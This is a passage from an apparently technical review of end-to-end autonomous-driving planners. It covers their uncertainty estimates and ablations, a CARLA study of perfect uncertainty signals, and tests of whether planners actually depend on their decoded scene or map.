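The planner combines these values with its features for each object and map line. The values also control a gate, which multiplies information from the past by learned numbers between 0 and 1. In SparseDrive, the gate acts on what the model stored about the scene at earlier time steps. In DiffusionDrive, it acts on the car's own past commands, speeds and accelerations.

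| SparseDrive version, on nuScenes | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With map uncertainty | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With road-user uncertainty | 0.57 m | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.56 m | 0.09% |
| With both and the gate | 0.57 m | 0.07% |

Map uncertainty alone changes almost nothing in this table. This is consistent with UncAD, where map uncertainty reduced only departures from the drivable area, which the table doesn't measure. Uncertainty about road users brings the planned path closer to the human driver's but raises the collision rate until Gao and colleagues add the gate. With DiffusionDrive on difficult NAVSIM scenes, road-user uncertainty raises the score from 25.9 to 26.7, and adding the gate raises it to 28.7.

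The gate therefore seems to matter more than the uncertainty estimates. Neither ablation includes a gate controlled by ordinary features, so the improvement could come from weighting the past differently, even without uncertainty estimates. In Gao and colleagues' example of a complex scene, the gate draws on more of the car's own history. That may help, but a planner can also copy its previous actions from this history.

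Gao and colleagues call their uncertainties well calibrated because, in their pictures, *b* is larger on the hidden side of a vehicle than on the visible side. This pattern is sensible, but it doesn't test calibration. Anyone with the labelled data could do that by checking whether 90% of the true coordinates lie within 2.3*b* of μ, as they should for a Laplace distribution.

All three methods mainly estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Ryu et al. and Gao et al. both leave epistemic uncertainty, the model's own uncertainty, to future work. On an unfamiliar kind of road, the map could therefore be badly wrong even where *b* is small.

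### Driving with a perfect uncertainty signal

Even a correct uncertainty estimate helps only if the planner responds to it well. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this in CARLA. The agents learned by trial and error to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind other cars, using only the accelerator and brake. Each agent received a small top-down picture of the road, from which the researchers sometimes deleted cars. One agent also received a signal giving the exact type of deletion, which amounts to a perfect uncertainty estimate.

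In tests that mixed the different deletions, the informed agent finished 33% of its drives, compared with 58% for an agent trained on the same deletions without the signal. The informed agent braked less (57% of the time, compared with 70%) and stayed closer to the car in front (29 metres, compared with 38). Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise that it adapted to the situation. In one drive, it dropped back when cars ahead were missing from its picture and closed the gap when only the car behind was missing.

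The informed agent's total reward was also about 16% lower, which suggests it wasn't just trading safety for speed, since the reward favoured speed as well as finishing. It could have matched the other agent by ignoring the signal, so training probably hadn't found a good way to use it. The study appears to compare only one trained agent of each kind, and another training run could have turned out differently. The result is therefore weak evidence that such a signal does harm, but it shows that the signal doesn't automatically help.

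The same study tested how an agent trained on complete pictures drives when part of its input is missing. It covered 141 metres on average when every car was visible. When the nearest car in front was deleted, it covered 44 metres and always crashed. The agent clearly depended on the cars in the picture, though it had no other way to detect them.

### Does the plan depend on the decoded scene?

An end-to-end planner often has other ways of detecting a car, so its map can be accurate even if its planned path doesn't depend on the map. *MAP* (2025) argues that planners often underuse their maps, and that most models treat mapping only as an extra training task. According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), work on the planner PARA-Drive showed that engineers can remove some modules without making the car drive worse.

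In *DriveMamba* (2026), enlarging part of the network improved planning but slightly lowered overall perception scores. Perception of the closest objects in the car's path still improved, so an overall perception score may not be the right way to judge a planner.

An assessor can test the dependence directly:

1. Run the planner on a scene and save its path.
2. Keep the images and the car's own motion fixed, and change one item in the intermediate output. For example, delete a vehicle or move a kerb by a metre.
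3. Rerun only the planning part and measure how far the path moves.
4. Make a similar change to something irrelevant, such as a car parked far off the road, and compare the results.

If the path stays the same, the planner may not use the item, or it may get the same information from other features. Editing the object out of the camera images as well can help distinguish these cases.

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on SparseDrive. In 81 nuScenes frames, they zeroed the features of one detected road user at a time and reran the planning part, covering 4,016 detections. They used each road user's position, speed, class and detection confidence to judge whether it could physically affect the car. Removing a relevant road user changed the path about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one.

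This is good evidence that SparseDrive's path depends on the road users it detects, and mostly on the right ones. But the ratio doesn't measure how strong that dependence is. Shifts of 2 metres and 20 centimetres would give about the same ratio as shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 centimetre. The result is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that VAD's path error barely rises when its cameras are blank.

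In some frames, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the planned path as much as a relevant one did. With about 50 detections per frame, the largest of many small effects can look large, but the path still shouldn't shift because of a car parked far off the road. Removing these irrelevant road users changed the standard path error by less than 0.1 metres, so ordinary open-loop scores would hardly have revealed the problem.

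Another approach is to give the decoded scene to a different planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners, which apply hand-written methods to the detected objects, their predicted movements and the road map. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real drives, nine of them scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8.

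UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In those runs, the best textbook planner completed the route 31 times and hit a car 131 times. In one scene, UniAD's perception detected a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its planner drove into the car after four seconds, while the textbook planner steered around it.

Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner rather than its perception. This is probably right for most of them, although the cameras recorded different images once the two paths diverged, and a car that arrives later may avoid a crash by chance. The improvement was largest where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so a slower start doesn't explain all of it. The cause of the 131 other crashes remains unclear because Look didn't give the planners the true positions of the objects. The results cover only one end-to-end model, and the simulator inserts only cars.

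Replacing the planner can show that the decoded scene contained enough information to avoid a crash. It doesn't show whether UniAD's planner ignored the car or responded to it too weakly. Deleting the car's features, as in Guo and colleagues' test, would help distinguish these two explanations.

The ablations in UncAD, SUPER-AD and UniUncer don't settle whether a finished planner uses its uncertainty estimates, *b*, because most of the ablations compare separately trained models. Training with uncertainty can improve a model's other features even if the planner makes little use of *b*. An assessor could test this without retraining by swapping the values of *b* between map points. If the planned paths barely changed, the planner would hardly be using those values. UncAD and SUPER-AD also use the map directly to select a path, so the assessor can count how often this selection step changes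 which path is chosen.

### Objects outside the model's categories

UncAD estimates uncertainty for the map lines it predicts, and UniUncer does so for both map lines and road users. If the model misses a pedestrian, or if a fallen tree fits none of its categories, it may predict no box and therefore no *b*. The decoded scene can then show an empty road with no sign of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues' test has the same limit because it can only remove road users that the model has detected.

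SUPER-AD assigns class probabilities to every patch of ground. These must add up to 1 over the classes it knows, so it has to represent a mattress on the road as some mixture of those classes. A large σ there would be a useful warning, but the model learns σ from its mistakes in training and may confidently label the mattress as road if the training data contained nothing like it. *ROSE-Drive* also processes laser measurements into a record of occupied space, which can in principle include an obstacle without classifying it.

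A missing box doesn't prove that the planner will ignore the object, because the planner may respond to image features that none of its outputs show. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner without perception labels. The planner refines and scores each candidate path using the parts of the camera images that lie along it, and it achieves 94.2 on the first version of NAVSIM, slightly above DrivoR. A planner trained this way needn't output a map or boxes, so an assessor would have to put a fallen tree in its path to find out whether it would brake for one.
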